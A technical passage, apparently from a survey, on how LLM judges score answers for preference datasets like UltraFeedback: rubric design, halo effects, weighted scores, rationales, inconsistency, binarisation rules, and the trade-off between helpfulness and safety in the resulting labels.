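Melikidze and colleagues dropped the calibration principle because they were concerned that judges might penalize expressions of doubt, though they did not measure this. Their concern is reasonable because, under the rubric, a correct answer that the judge considers unconfident should get a 4 for honesty instead of a 5. A judge could therefore lower the score just by following the instructions, even if it had no bias against doubt.

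Cui and colleagues used 80% as the example in their instruction to state a confidence level. In the rubric, 80% is at the top of the band for "leaning confident", and anything higher counts as high confidence. A correct answer with a stated confidence of 80% could reasonably get a 4 or a 5, depending on how the judge reads the bands, while the same answer without a percentage would clearly get a 5.

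Judges could also penalise hedging under the other criteria, though the rubrics for those criteria give them no reason to. For example, a judge might consider "it is probably 1912" less helpful than "it is 1912". Cui and colleagues compared average scores under the different principles they gave models, but those principles change what a model writes as well as how certain it sounds. A cleaner test would take a fixed set of answers, add or remove only the hedges, and check which scores change.

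A single rubric for overall quality can penalize careful doubt more heavily than a separate honesty rubric does, even when the doubt is justified. The software library distilabel reproduces the four rubrics of Cui and colleagues in slightly shortened form and adds a fifth for overall quality. To get a 5 under this rubric, an answer must be accurate, confident, aligned with the instructions and free of hallucinations. The honesty rubric, by contrast, allows a 5 for an answer that flags its own minor errors.

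### Do judges keep the criteria apart?

People who rate others on several qualities often let one strong impression affect every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. A language model could do the same, for example by giving a fluent, well-organised answer a high score for truthfulness without checking the facts. If so, the four scores would contain much less information than they appear to.

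Developers reduce one source of this problem by having the judge assess each criterion in a separate prompt. Each prompt leaves out the earlier scores, so the judge can't copy them. But the judge still reads the same answer each time, so the answer's style can influence all four scores.

The scores could be highly correlated without a halo effect. Even a perfect judge would score a factual error low on helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, because all three rubrics mention correctness. Capable models also tend to do better on every criterion. The GPT models' lead on all four criteria in UltraFeedback could therefore reflect real ability, a halo effect or both. The judge doesn't seem to have ranked the models identically on every criterion, since Llama 2 Chat scored relatively high on honesty. Cui and colleagues published each model's average scores but not the correlations between the four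 scores across individual answers.

GPT-4's explanations of its scores provide more direct evidence. In the vitamin D example, it marked down two answers on instruction-following for lacking detail, although the user had asked only for the general consensus. Detail belongs to the helpfulness rubric, so GPT-4 seems to have counted part of helpfulness in the instruction-following score.

In its explanations, the judge also praised the two top-scoring answers for recommending that the user consult a healthcare professional, but didn't mention that the other two gave the same advice. This is consistent with the judge forming an overall impression first and then finding reasons for it. But this is a single example that Cui and colleagues chose to illustrate the dataset, so it can't show how common the problem is.

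Cui and colleagues also trained one reward model on the average of the four scores and another on a single overall score from GPT-4, adding the same human-labelled data to both training sets. They then measured how often each model predicted people's choices on four datasets. The model trained on the average of the four scores was right 71.0% of the time on average, and the model trained on the overall score was right 69.9% of the time. Most of the difference came from one dataset, WebGPT, where they scored 65.2% and 62.0% respectively.

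The small gain from scoring the four criteria separately is compatible with a halo effect but is weak evidence for one. One might expect a larger gain if the criteria captured very different qualities, but the two scoring methods differed in more than the number of criteria. GPT-4 saw all four answers to a prompt together when it gave the separate scores, but saw one at a time when it gave the overall score. Cui and colleagues suggest that seeing answers one at a time may have made its standards less consistent. Averaging the four separate scores also discards any information about how they differ.

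To measure the effect properly, researchers would need answers that fail on only one criterion. Lambert and colleagues' instruction-following set already contains some, because its rejected answers respond to a version of the prompt with one constraint removed. Such an answer may still be accurate, useful and suitably confident. A judge that distinguishes the criteria should lower its score for instruction-following and leave the other three almost unchanged.

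### What the criteria leave out

None of the four rubrics mentions harm. A clear, accurate and detailed guide to breaking into someone's email account could get the full 20 points, while a polite refusal would get between 10 and 13. A developer who wants the model to refuse such requests therefore needs another source of labels.

Cui and colleagues warn that models trained on their data could still behave toxically or unethically if users provoke them. Adding conversations about safety without changing the rubrics could make this worse, because the judge would have more chances to rank a harmful answer above a refusal. Bai and colleagues avoided this in *Constitutional AI* by giving the judge principles about harm.

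The criteria also omit privacy, fairness and respect for the user, unless the prompt mentions them. An answer that reveals a private person's address may be truthful and follow the instruction exactly. The criteria do not clearly cover the quality of creative writing either. A judge can check whether a poem has the requested number of lines, but the helpfulness scale describes accuracy and depth of information, so the judge has to decide for itself whether a dull poem deserves a lower score than a good one.

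## How a judge turns an answer into a score

A rubric defines what a 3 or a 5 means, but a developer must also decide how the judge produces the score. The developer can have the judge score each answer or choose between two, show it one answer at a time or several together, request one overall score or one per criterion, and ask for an explanation or only a verdict. These decisions can change which answer wins even if the judge and the answers stay the same.

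### Scores and comparisons

In pointwise scoring, the judge gives each answer its own number, and the answer with the higher number wins. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one, though it can sometimes declare a tie. In joint scoring, the judge reads several answers in one prompt but still gives each its own number.

Pointwise scoring takes far fewer judgments than pairwise comparison when there are many answers. Thirty answers to one prompt need 30 scores per criterion, but they form 435 pairs. A judge usually compares each pair in both orders, because position can affect its choice, which brings the total to 870 comparisons. Scores also show how large the gap between two answers is. However, pairwise comparison doesn't require the judge to use a rating such as 4 consistently from one answer to the next.

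Whether direct comparison or scoring each answer alone is more accurate seems to depend on the judge. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested four judges on RewardBench. GPT-4o picked the right answer 90.5% of the time by direct comparison and 88.0% by scoring each answer alone. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3% against 74.2%. The researchers suggest that only a strong judge can make good use of a second answer in the prompt.

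He and colleagues measured how the judge's prompt format affects the model trained on its scores. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 9, using six formats for the judging prompt. The researchers then trained the same eight-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels and averaged its results on five benchmarks. The model's average before this training was 34.03.

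| Answers shown together | Guidelines | Written reasons | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | No | 43.45 |
| Two | None | No | 41.47 |
| Two | None | Yes | 41.75 |
| Two | General | No | 41.30 |
| Two | General | Yes | 41.23 |
| Two | Specific to the question | Yes | 40.33 |

The simplest format, in which the judge scored one answer at a time without guidelines or written reasons, won by almost two points. The judge gave numerical scores in all six formats, so the experiment compares scoring answers separately with scoring them together, and doesn't test direct choices between answers. It also didn't test adding guidelines or written reasons when the judge saw only one answer, so we can't tell whether either would have improved the winning format.

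### UltraFeedback's four techniques

Cui and colleagues expected GPT-4's scores to be partly subjective and partly random, and they used four techniques to make them steadier:

- **Decomposition.** GPT-4 scored the four criteria separately instead of judging overall quality.
- **A written standard.** Each prompt described what earns each score from 1 to 5.
- **Joint scoring.** GPT-4 saw all four answers to a question in one prompt, so that its standard would not drift between runs.
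- **A rationale.** GPT-4 explained each score by reference to the written standard.

Each question therefore took four calls to GPT-4, and each call returned four scores and four rationales. The whole dataset needed about 256,000 calls. Scoring each answer in its own call would have taken just over a million.

When a judge scores several answers together, each score depends partly on the other answers, even if the scale is meant to be absolute. In the vitamin D example, where the scores were 3, 4, 5 and 5, GPT-4's own answer got the 4. It may have looked thin next to Llama 2's numbered list of recommendations, and might have got a 5 if judged alone. Researchers would have to score it again without the others to find out.

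A relative scale does little harm if the developer only wants to rank answers to the same question. It matters more if the developer also discards answers below a fixed score, because a 4 may mean something different when the other three answers are weak than when they are strong. Whole-number scores can also tie. In the example, two answers score 5 for instruction-following, so that score can't be used to rank one above the other.

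A language model writes from left to right, so a rationale can influence the score only if it comes first. Cui and colleagues describe the rationale as reasoning that comes before the score, but most of the printed vitamin D annotations give the rating first. If GPT-4 produced its output in the printed order, those rationales justify ratings it had already given.

### Which of the techniques helped?

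Cui and colleagues' main evidence is the comparison from the previous section, in which the reward model trained on criterion scores beat the one trained on overall scores by 1.1 points on average and by 3.2 on WebGPT. But GPT-4 also produced the overall scores in a different way. It saw answers one at a time and acted as a teacher, writing advice on how to improve each answer before scoring it from 1 to 10. Only the top and bottom scores were described. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

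The WebGPT result is probably the more informative of the two. Over half of the training pairs for both reward models came from three human-labelled datasets, which also supplied the other three test sets. The two models scored within one point of each other on each of those tests, perhaps because the human labels were enough to do well on them. The training mix contained no WebGPT data, so the AI labels had more influence on that result.

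To separate the causes, researchers would need to vary one at a time, for example by collecting overall scores jointly and separately on the same scale. Wang, Zhang and Choi did this for pairs of answers, using a scale from 1 to 9. Joint scoring raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MT-Bench from 83.2% to 86.8% but slightly lowered it on RewardBench, from 88.0% to 87.6%. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on both benchmarks. Joint scoring may therefore have helped GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, but it may not help other judges.

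There is less evidence about splitting the judgment into separate criteria. Melikidze and colleagues kept the four criteria separate in ActiveUltraFeedback, citing an earlier finding that this works best for synthetic data, but dropped joint scoring and rationales. Their judge outputs only one digit for each criterion.

### Probability-weighted scores

A single digit hides how close the judge came to choosing another one. Before a language model writes its next token (a word or part of a word), it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Melikidze and colleagues take the logits of the digits 1 to 5, written here as ℓ(1) to ℓ(5), and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1:

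P(k) = e^ℓ(k) / (e^ℓ(1) + e^ℓ(2) + e^ℓ(3) + e^ℓ(4) + e^ℓ(5)).

They then multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results:

score = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5) = Σ k·P(k).

The weighted score is the average the judge would give if it scored the same answer many times, drawing each digit with its assigned probability. Suppose that for answer A the judge gives 4 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.7. The score is 4 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = 4.7. If the probabilities for answer B are 0.45 and 0.55, its score is 4.55. With whole-number scoring, the judge writes the more probable digit, so both answers get a 5, whereas the weighted scores put A ahead by 0.15.

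Ties are common because judges tend to favour high numbers. Melikidze and colleagues call this score saturation. When most decent answers get a 5, whole-number scores can't rank them.

An average also loses information. If a judge gives equal probability to scores of 1 and 5, the weighted score is 3, the same as for an answer that is certain to get a 3. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried subtracting a measure of how far the score might fall below its average. In this example, the deduction is √(0.5 × 2²), or about 1.41, so the first answer drops to 1.59 while the second stays at 3. Subtracting this measure raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but made almost no difference on MT-Bench.

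### Do the weighted scores pick the right answer?

Melikidze and colleagues compared four ways of getting scores from Qwen3-235B on 60,829 samples, each with two answers. Their "win rate" is the share of samples in which the preferred answer scored strictly higher. The fourth column below is the remainder, in which the other answer must have scored higher.

| Method | Win rate | Ties | Remainder | Unreadable outputs |
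|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted | 76.70% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0 |
| Whole number | 75.36% | 14.7% | 9.9% | 275 |
| Probability-weighted, with reasoning | 73.54% | 11.3% | 15.2% | 120 |
| Whole number, with reasoning | 73.37% | 12.1% | 14.5% | 20,181 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat the top row as the best result, but they don't specify who or what decided which answer was "preferred", so the win rate can't be read as agreement with people. The win rate also counts ties as failures, which favours methods that never produce ties.

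Going by the remainder column, settling the whole-number ties by coin toss would have raised the win rate in the second row to about 82.7%, well above the 76.7% for weighted scores. Either the weighted scores broke ties much worse than chance and overturned some clear verdicts, or the percentages in the table weren't calculated on the same basis. Either way, the table is weak evidence that weighted scores produce better labels.

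The same researchers have better evidence from tests with known answers. On RewardBench 2, the judge averaged 74.4% with weighted scores and 69.8% with its most probable digit. The gap was larger on the part that measures how judges handle similar answers (83.3% against 72.9%). On AlpacaEval data, weighted scores agreed with people 62.7% of the time and whole numbers 60.4%, but whole numbers had a slightly higher rank correlation with the human annotations (0.70 against 0.67).

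Wang, Zhang and Choi found that whole-number scores from 1 to 9 tied 17% of the time for GPT-4o and 35% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench. In those ties, the weighted score picked the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. So the probabilities contain useful information that the digit leaves out. Across all their judges, formats and test sets, they counted a tie as half right, and the weighted score was still more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

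A finer scale didn't eliminate ties between whole-number scores. When Wang, Zhang and Choi extended the scale from 9 points to 99, the tie rate fell to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose to 20% for GPT-4o.

More accurate scores don't necessarily produce a better model. A study by He and colleagues found that labels from whole-number scores led to a model that was 1.4 points better on average than labels from weighted scores, and 1.9 points better than labels from the average of five random draws. They suggest that always taking the most probable digit avoids noise. Whole-number scores may also help by filtering out close pairs. If tied pairs are dropped, every remaining pair differs by at least one point, whereas weighted scores also admit pairs with tiny and perhaps meaningless gaps.

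Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, got the opposite result with weighted scores on a 100-point scale. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 19.1% to 20.5% for a model based on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 16.8% to 18.5% for one based on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with using whole-number scores from 1 to 5. The researchers changed both the scale and the weighting. The differences in both studies are small, so a developer should probably test both methods on their own data.

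### Do written reasons help?

Language models solve many maths problems more reliably when they work through the steps before answering, and early experiments suggested that judges benefit in the same way. Cui and colleagues asked for rationales partly because of this. Later studies found that a short explanation often makes scores worse.

Wang, Zhang and Choi asked their judges for scores with and without writing a brief explanation first. With weighted scores, the judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, skipping the explanation raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%. With whole-number scores, accuracy rose less, from 69.6% to 72.2%.

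They attribute this to the way an explanation narrows the judge's options. Suppose a judge is undecided between a score of 3 and a 5 because an answer is accurate but short. If it starts by writing that the answer lacks detail, a 3 becomes almost certain. If it had started with the accuracy, it might have given a 5. The probabilities after the explanation reflect only the argument the judge happened to write down, so they no longer show its original doubt. In GPT-4o's separate scores on RewardBench, the average spread of the probabilities was less than half as large with an explanation as without one.

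Melikidze and colleagues saw a stronger version of the same effect. In 88.4% of samples, Qwen3-235B with reasoning switched on put all its measurable probability on a single digit for every criterion and both answers. The weighted score was then a whole number, so ties reappear in the third row of their table. Reasoning also slowed the judge from about 12,000 samples an hour to 800, and about 4% of its whole-number outputs were unreadable because they didn't follow the required format.

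Asking a judge for reasons helps in some settings. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained as a judge, chose the better of two MT-Bench answers 75.4% of the time with an explanation and only 33.4% without one, which is worse than guessing. Wang, Zhang and Choi think small judges need the extra steps to compare two answers directly. But in the experiment by He and colleagues, adding reasons made little difference to the trained model, raising its average by 0.28 points without guidelines and lowering it by 0.07 with general guidelines.

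Longer reasoning may affect a judge's verdicts differently from a brief explanation. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that its verdicts became more consistent as effort increased. But a model trained to reason isn't necessarily a good judge. Wang, Song and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Its scores contradicted its own comparisons 58.8% of the time, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary version. They suspect that training focused on maths had damaged its ability to judge.

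The studies support leaving out short explanations when a developer uses weighted scores. They don't show whether a current reasoning model should reason before judging, because the judges tested date from 2025 or earlier and Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one explanation prompt per format. People can also read explanations to look for mistakes. A judge could write its explanation after the score, which would leave the score's probabilities unchanged, but the judge would then be justifying a score it had already chosen.

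### When scores and comparisons disagree

A judge may give answer A a 4 and answer B a 3 when it scores them separately, then choose B when it sees them side by side. Wang, Song and colleagues measured how often this happens, using about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard. They counted a conflict whenever the two methods disagreed, including when one gave a tie and the other a winner. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the conflict rate was 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for Llama-3.2-3B.

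Some conflicts between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons come from the coarse scale. Two answers of different quality can both get a 4, and any preference between them in a direct comparison then counts as a conflict. For Llama-3.1-70B, weighted scores reduced the conflict rate to 17.1%, a 100-point scale reduced it to 17.9%, and the two together reduced it to 14.9%. They helped GPT-4o less, leaving a rate of 22.6%, so many of its conflicts must have another cause.

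A judge's scores and comparisons conflict much more often when the answers are similar. Feng and colleagues collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores and comparisons matched 46% to 78% of the time on the easy version, depending on the judge, and at most 42% of the time on the hard version. Ties probably account for some of the difference, since answers from one model will often get the same score.

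The hard version resembles on-policy data, since one model wrote all the answers. For such data, the choice of format could decide the label in a large share of pairs. The fact that two formats conflict doesn't show which one is right.

### Cycles among comparisons

Comparisons can also contradict each other. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pointwise scores can't produce this cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C.

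The Bradley–Terry model also can't represent a cycle, because it gives every answer a single hidden score. When a reward model trains on all three pairs, scoring A above B and B above C increases the penalty for the third pair, C over A. The total penalty is lowest when all three answers have the same score, which gives each preference a probability of 0.5, so the reward model learns nothing from these labels about which answer is best.

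Wang, Song and colleagues checked groups of answers for cycles and for contradictory ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A doesn't tie with C. At least one of these problems appeared in 15.2% of five-answer groups with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 24.3% with GPT-4o and 54.7% with Llama-3.2-3B.

Most of these problems involved ties, and the usual way of handling answer order creates many ties. Developers have the judge compare each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Wang, Song and colleagues instead add up the probabilities from both orders and choose the verdict with the highest total. For example, the judge might give A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and a tie 0.1 in the first order, then A 0.4, B 0.5 and a tie 0.1 in the second. The usual method records a tie because the verdicts differ. The new method chooses A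 because the totals are 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for a tie.

This reduced the share of inconsistent groups of five to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and 6.0% for GPT-4o. The judges' agreement with human-checked reference verdicts also rose slightly, from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o. Wang, Zhang and Choi likewise found that combining the probabilities before choosing a winner works better than combining two finished verdicts. When Llama-3.1-8B gave written reasons and could declare a tie, combining the probabilities first raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

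The fall in inconsistency somewhat overstates the improvement, because a method that produces fewer ties has fewer opportunities for contradictions involving ties. Some of these contradictions are also reasonable. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, a judge may call each pair a tie but still prefer A to C. Small differences in quality don't justify a true cycle, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

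Datasets that keep only one pair per prompt never show a cycle, which needs at least three pairs. The unstable judgements that cause cycles can still affect the labels, but the developer can't see them in the finished data.

### Fixing a rubric for each question

Contradictions may arise when the judge changes its standard from pair to pair. It might compare A and B on accuracy, B and C on clarity, and C and A on detail. Feng and colleagues call this "situational preference". To test it, they had the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to all 15 pairs of answers.

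They measured inconsistency in two ways. The first was the share of pairs for which the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The second was the smallest number of verdicts, out of 30 per question, that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. On the hard version, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict on 25% of pairs and needed about four changes per question for a consistent ranking. Keeping the rubric fixed reduced the first measure by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%, so a shifting standard seems to explain some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

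UltraFeedback also uses a fixed written standard, but it is the same for every question. The standard includes depth as part of helpfulness without specifying what depth means for a question about vitamin D. A separate rubric for each question can specify this.

However, He and colleagues got their worst result, 40.33, with guidelines written for each question. They think these guidelines narrowed what the judge considered and introduced errors. This result is compatible with that of Feng and colleagues, who measured consistency rather than the quality of a trained model. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, and a poor rubric could make a judge repeat the same mistake on every pair.

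Feng and colleagues found that more consistent judges tend to be more accurate. Across 13 models, the rank correlation between the second measure and the error rate on RewardBench 2 questions was 0.88. But more capable models are likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, so this comparison between models doesn't show that making a given judge more consistent, with a rubric or by other means, also makes it more accurate.

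## From four scores to one preferred answer

A judge that scores four answers on four criteria produces sixteen scores for each prompt, but DPO needs one chosen answer and one rejected answer. Binarisation reduces the scores to such a pair. Developers usually average each answer's four scores, choose the answer with the highest average, and draw the rejected answer at random from those that scored lower. Tunstall and colleagues preferred a random draw to always taking the lowest-scored answer because it gives more varied pairs and makes DPO's task harder.

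Suppose that the judge gives these scores to four answers:

| Answer | Instruction-following | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

A becomes the chosen answer, and B, C and D each have a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected one. The gap between the average scores of the chosen and rejected answers could be 0.25, 1.0 or 1.5, but the label is the same in each case.

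If B is drawn, the model learns to prefer A, which the judge rated as nearly half false, to B, which has only slight errors. A judge that followed the rubrics exactly would rarely give A's scores, because an answer with that many errors shouldn't get a 5 for helpfulness. But the judge scores each criterion in a separate prompt, so the scores can conflict.

A binary label also omits how good the two answers are. He et al. compared pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 out of 9 with pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less, while keeping the score gaps within pairs similar. The model trained on the high-scoring pairs did 9.35 points better on average. A pair with scores of 9 and 7 therefore seems more useful than one with 3 and 1, but binary labels don't distinguish them.

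Tied scores are another problem because they make the choice of preferred answer arbitrary unless the developer has other evidence. *When Data is the Algorithm*, a 2025 comparison of preference datasets, notes that GPT-4 frequently gave the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback the same score. But equal scores don't always mean equal quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate two answers separately and then compare them. Even when both answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

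### What an average assumes

A wins on the average, but other reasonable rules choose B:

| Rule | A | B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four scores | 4.0 | 3.75 | A |
| Highest minimum score | 2 | 3 | B |
| Truthfulness first, other criteria only to break ties | 2 | 4 | B |
| Mean with truthfulness counted twice | 3.6 | 3.8 | B |

Averaging the scores assumes that every step on the scale is equally large, but the rubrics only put the scores in order, and the steps represent different kinds of improvement. For helpfulness, an answer that scores 2 has confusing errors, one that scores 3 is correct, and one that scores 4 adds detail. A developer could reasonably consider the step from 2 to 3 larger than the step from 3 to 4.

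Changing the value of a single score can change which answer wins. On two criteria, an answer with scores of 5 and 2 beats one with two 3s by 7 to 6. If a 3 is worth 3.6 and the other scores keep their values, the second answer wins by 7.2 to 7. Both calculations keep the scores in the same order, so the rubric provides no basis for choosing between them.

A plain average also gives every criterion the same weight, which is a decision about what matters even if the developer chose it only for simplicity. A leads B by one point on instruction-following and two on helpfulness, and trails by two on truthfulness. B would win if truthfulness counted more than 1.5 times as much as each of the other criteria.

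Finally, an average lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. In the example, extra detail and closer attention to the instructions make up for false content. Different weights change how much one criterion can offset another, but they don't prevent it. This may be acceptable when a user wants ideas for a party, but less so when they ask about the dose of a medicine.

Rules that prevent high scores from offsetting a low one also have problems. Ranking answers by their lowest score puts one with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 below one with four 3s, and it produces many ties. Putting truthfulness first would favour "I don't know", which gets a 5 for truthfulness, over an excellent answer with one slight error. A compromise is to exclude answers below a minimum truthfulness score and rank the rest by their average score, although a fixed minimum is less dependable with joint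 scoring.

The choice of rule matters only when the answers have different strengths. If one answer scores at least as high as another on every criterion and higher on some, none of these rules will rank it lower.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

Even with equal weights, some criteria affect the ranking more than others. If a judge gives almost every answer a 5 for truthfulness but uses the whole scale for helpfulness, truthfulness adds about the same amount to every average, so helpfulness determines most rankings.

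The effect is easy to calculate if the four scores vary independently. Let s be a criterion's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores spread around their mean. The criterion's share of the variation in the average is

share = s² / (sum of s² over all four criteria).

Suppose the standard deviation s is 1.2 for helpfulness and 0.6 for each of the other three criteria. Helpfulness then accounts for 1.44 / (1.44 + 3 × 0.36), or 57%, of the variation in the combined score, and each other criterion accounts for 14%. Real scores are correlated, which changes these shares, but a criterion with a wider spread generally still has more influence.

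A developer can rescale the scores so that all four criteria have the same standard deviation. However, if answers barely differ in truthfulness, rescaling magnifies small differences that may be noise.

*MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives some evidence about which criteria separate the answers in UltraFeedback. Kim and Lee grouped 43,080 binarised pairs, all with complete scores and an overall preference for the chosen answer, by the criterion on which the chosen answer had its largest lead.

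| Criterion with the largest lead | Pairs | Share of assigned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 14,169 | 38% |
| Honesty | 11,393 | 30% |
| Instruction-following | 6,352 | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 5,749 | 15% |

The order partly reflects the tie-breaking rule. When several criteria tied for the largest lead, the pair counted towards whichever came first in the order helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, instruction-following. The helpfulness count therefore includes every such tie involving helpfulness, while the instruction-following count includes only pairs where instruction-following led outright. The counts suggest that the answers often differ most in helpfulness, but they don't show that helpfulness scores have the widest spread.

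In the other 5,417 pairs, about one in eight, the chosen answer did not score higher on any of the four criteria. No weighted average of the scores could have favoured it, so the overall preference must have had another source.

### The overall-score fault in UltraFeedback

Besides the four criterion scores, UltraFeedback contains an overall score out of 10, which GPT-4 gave each answer along with a written critique. Tunstall and colleagues write that Zephyr's chosen answers were those with the "highest mean score". According to Argilla, the data-annotation company behind distilabel, Zephyr's data used the overall scores instead. *SP²DPO* (2026) gives the same account of the published dataset, which researchers were still using in January 2026.

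Argilla found a fault in these scores by browsing the data. Its staff sorted the examples by the chosen answer's rating and noticed that some top-rated answers were bad. They then added GPT-4's critiques to the display and found highly negative ones next to an overall score of 10, the maximum. They soon identified hundreds of such cases and reported the error to UltraFeedback's developers and the Zephyr team. By the time they released their own model, they had narrowed the search to about 2,000 suspect examples.

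While work on the original data continued, Argilla made a new binarised version of UltraFeedback from the mean of the four criterion scores. The chosen answer changed in about half of the cases. The faulty scores can explain only a small part of this, because even if each of the 2,000 suspect examples had produced the wrong winner for a separate prompt, they would have affected only about 3% of prompts.

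Most of the changes must therefore come from other differences between the overall scores and the averages, including how each version resolves ties. Two independent random picks from four answers would differ 75% of the time. A disagreement rate of about 50% is closer to that chance level than to full agreement, even though GPT-4 supplied both sets of scores.

The fault was visible because the critiques contradicted the scores. Someone with only the chosen and rejected answers could still have noticed that some of the chosen answers were bad, but would have had no critique or score to show where the error came from.

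### How much the rule affects the trained model

Argilla used the new data to train Notus, a model with seven billion parameters. It followed Zephyr's recipe and changed only the preference data.

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| Average of seven academic benchmarks | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| TruthfulQA, one of the seven | 57.45 | 54.37 |

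The difference on AlpacaEval is smaller than the standard error of 1.03 points that Tunstall and colleagues report for Zephyr, so it could easily be due to chance. Notus did worse on TruthfulQA even though truthfulness and honesty now made up half of the score used to choose answers. But both models had trained on TruthfulQA questions, so this comparison is weak evidence of how truthful they are.

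Changing about half of the chosen answers made little difference to the benchmark results. The two rules may often have picked different answers of similar quality, or the benchmarks may not have measured what changed. The experiment also made two changes at once, removing the influence of the faulty scores and replacing the overall score with an average. Argilla left open which kind of score would work better once the faulty scores were fixed.

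Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared two ways of turning UltraFeedback's scores into preference pairs. They used a version of the dataset that Argilla had cleaned manually and stripped of TruthfulQA prompts. They chose the preferred answers once by overall score and once by the mean of the criteria scores, which gave 60,908 pairs each time. They then trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each set with DPO.

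| Category | Before DPO | Overall score | Mean of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Instruction-following | 44.2 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |

The mean of the criteria did better by 0.7 points overall, mainly because of reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following. This agrees with the small advantage that Cui and colleagues found for reward models trained on averaged scores. As in that experiment, GPT-4 produced the two kinds of score differently, so averaging may not have caused the improvement. Both versions improved the model by at least 3.5 points, so training on the data mattered much more than the choice of score.

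### Helpfulness and safety

The labels may favor some values over others even if benchmark averages change little. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines this by re-scoring 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback with other reward models and counting how often each model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one.

| Scorer | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, general quality | 73.0% |
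| ArmoRM-8B, general quality | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety score only | 45.2% |

ArmoRM, a multi-objective reward model, scores several attributes separately and can combine them into one number. Its safety score comes from training on BeaverTails, a separate safety dataset. Skywork is the more independent check on general quality because its developers trained it without UltraFeedback. *When Data is the Algorithm* also found that a separately trained reward model agreed with about 75% of the labels.

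The researchers conclude that the labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal standard of quality. The results support part of this conclusion. General reward models usually agree with the chosen answer, but a developer can't assume that it is also the safer one.

An agreement rate of 45.2% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to just under 50%. The reported p-value of 0.033 means that guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50% about 3% of the time.

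The pairs were also a random sample, and UltraFeedback was not designed to cover safety. Many prompts probably give a safety scorer little to judge. It still has to score both answers, and the difference between the scores may reflect length, tone or subject. A more informative test would use prompts where safety and helpfulness clearly conflict, such as requests for dangerous instructions, and check whether the label favours a refusal or a detailed answer.

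The four rubrics don't cover harm, so the dataset had no separate safety score for binarisation to discard. The results therefore don't show that binarisation removed information about safety. The researchers' earlier choice of what to measure mattered more.

Training results are also evidence against treating the low agreement rate as a measure of harm. Ivison and colleagues found that DPO on all of UltraFeedback left the safety score almost unchanged, although training on its ShareGPT prompts alone lowered the score from 91.8 to 87.5. Two datasets of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare chatbots, lowered it much further, to 67.3 and 58.1, so human labels can also favour unsafe answers.

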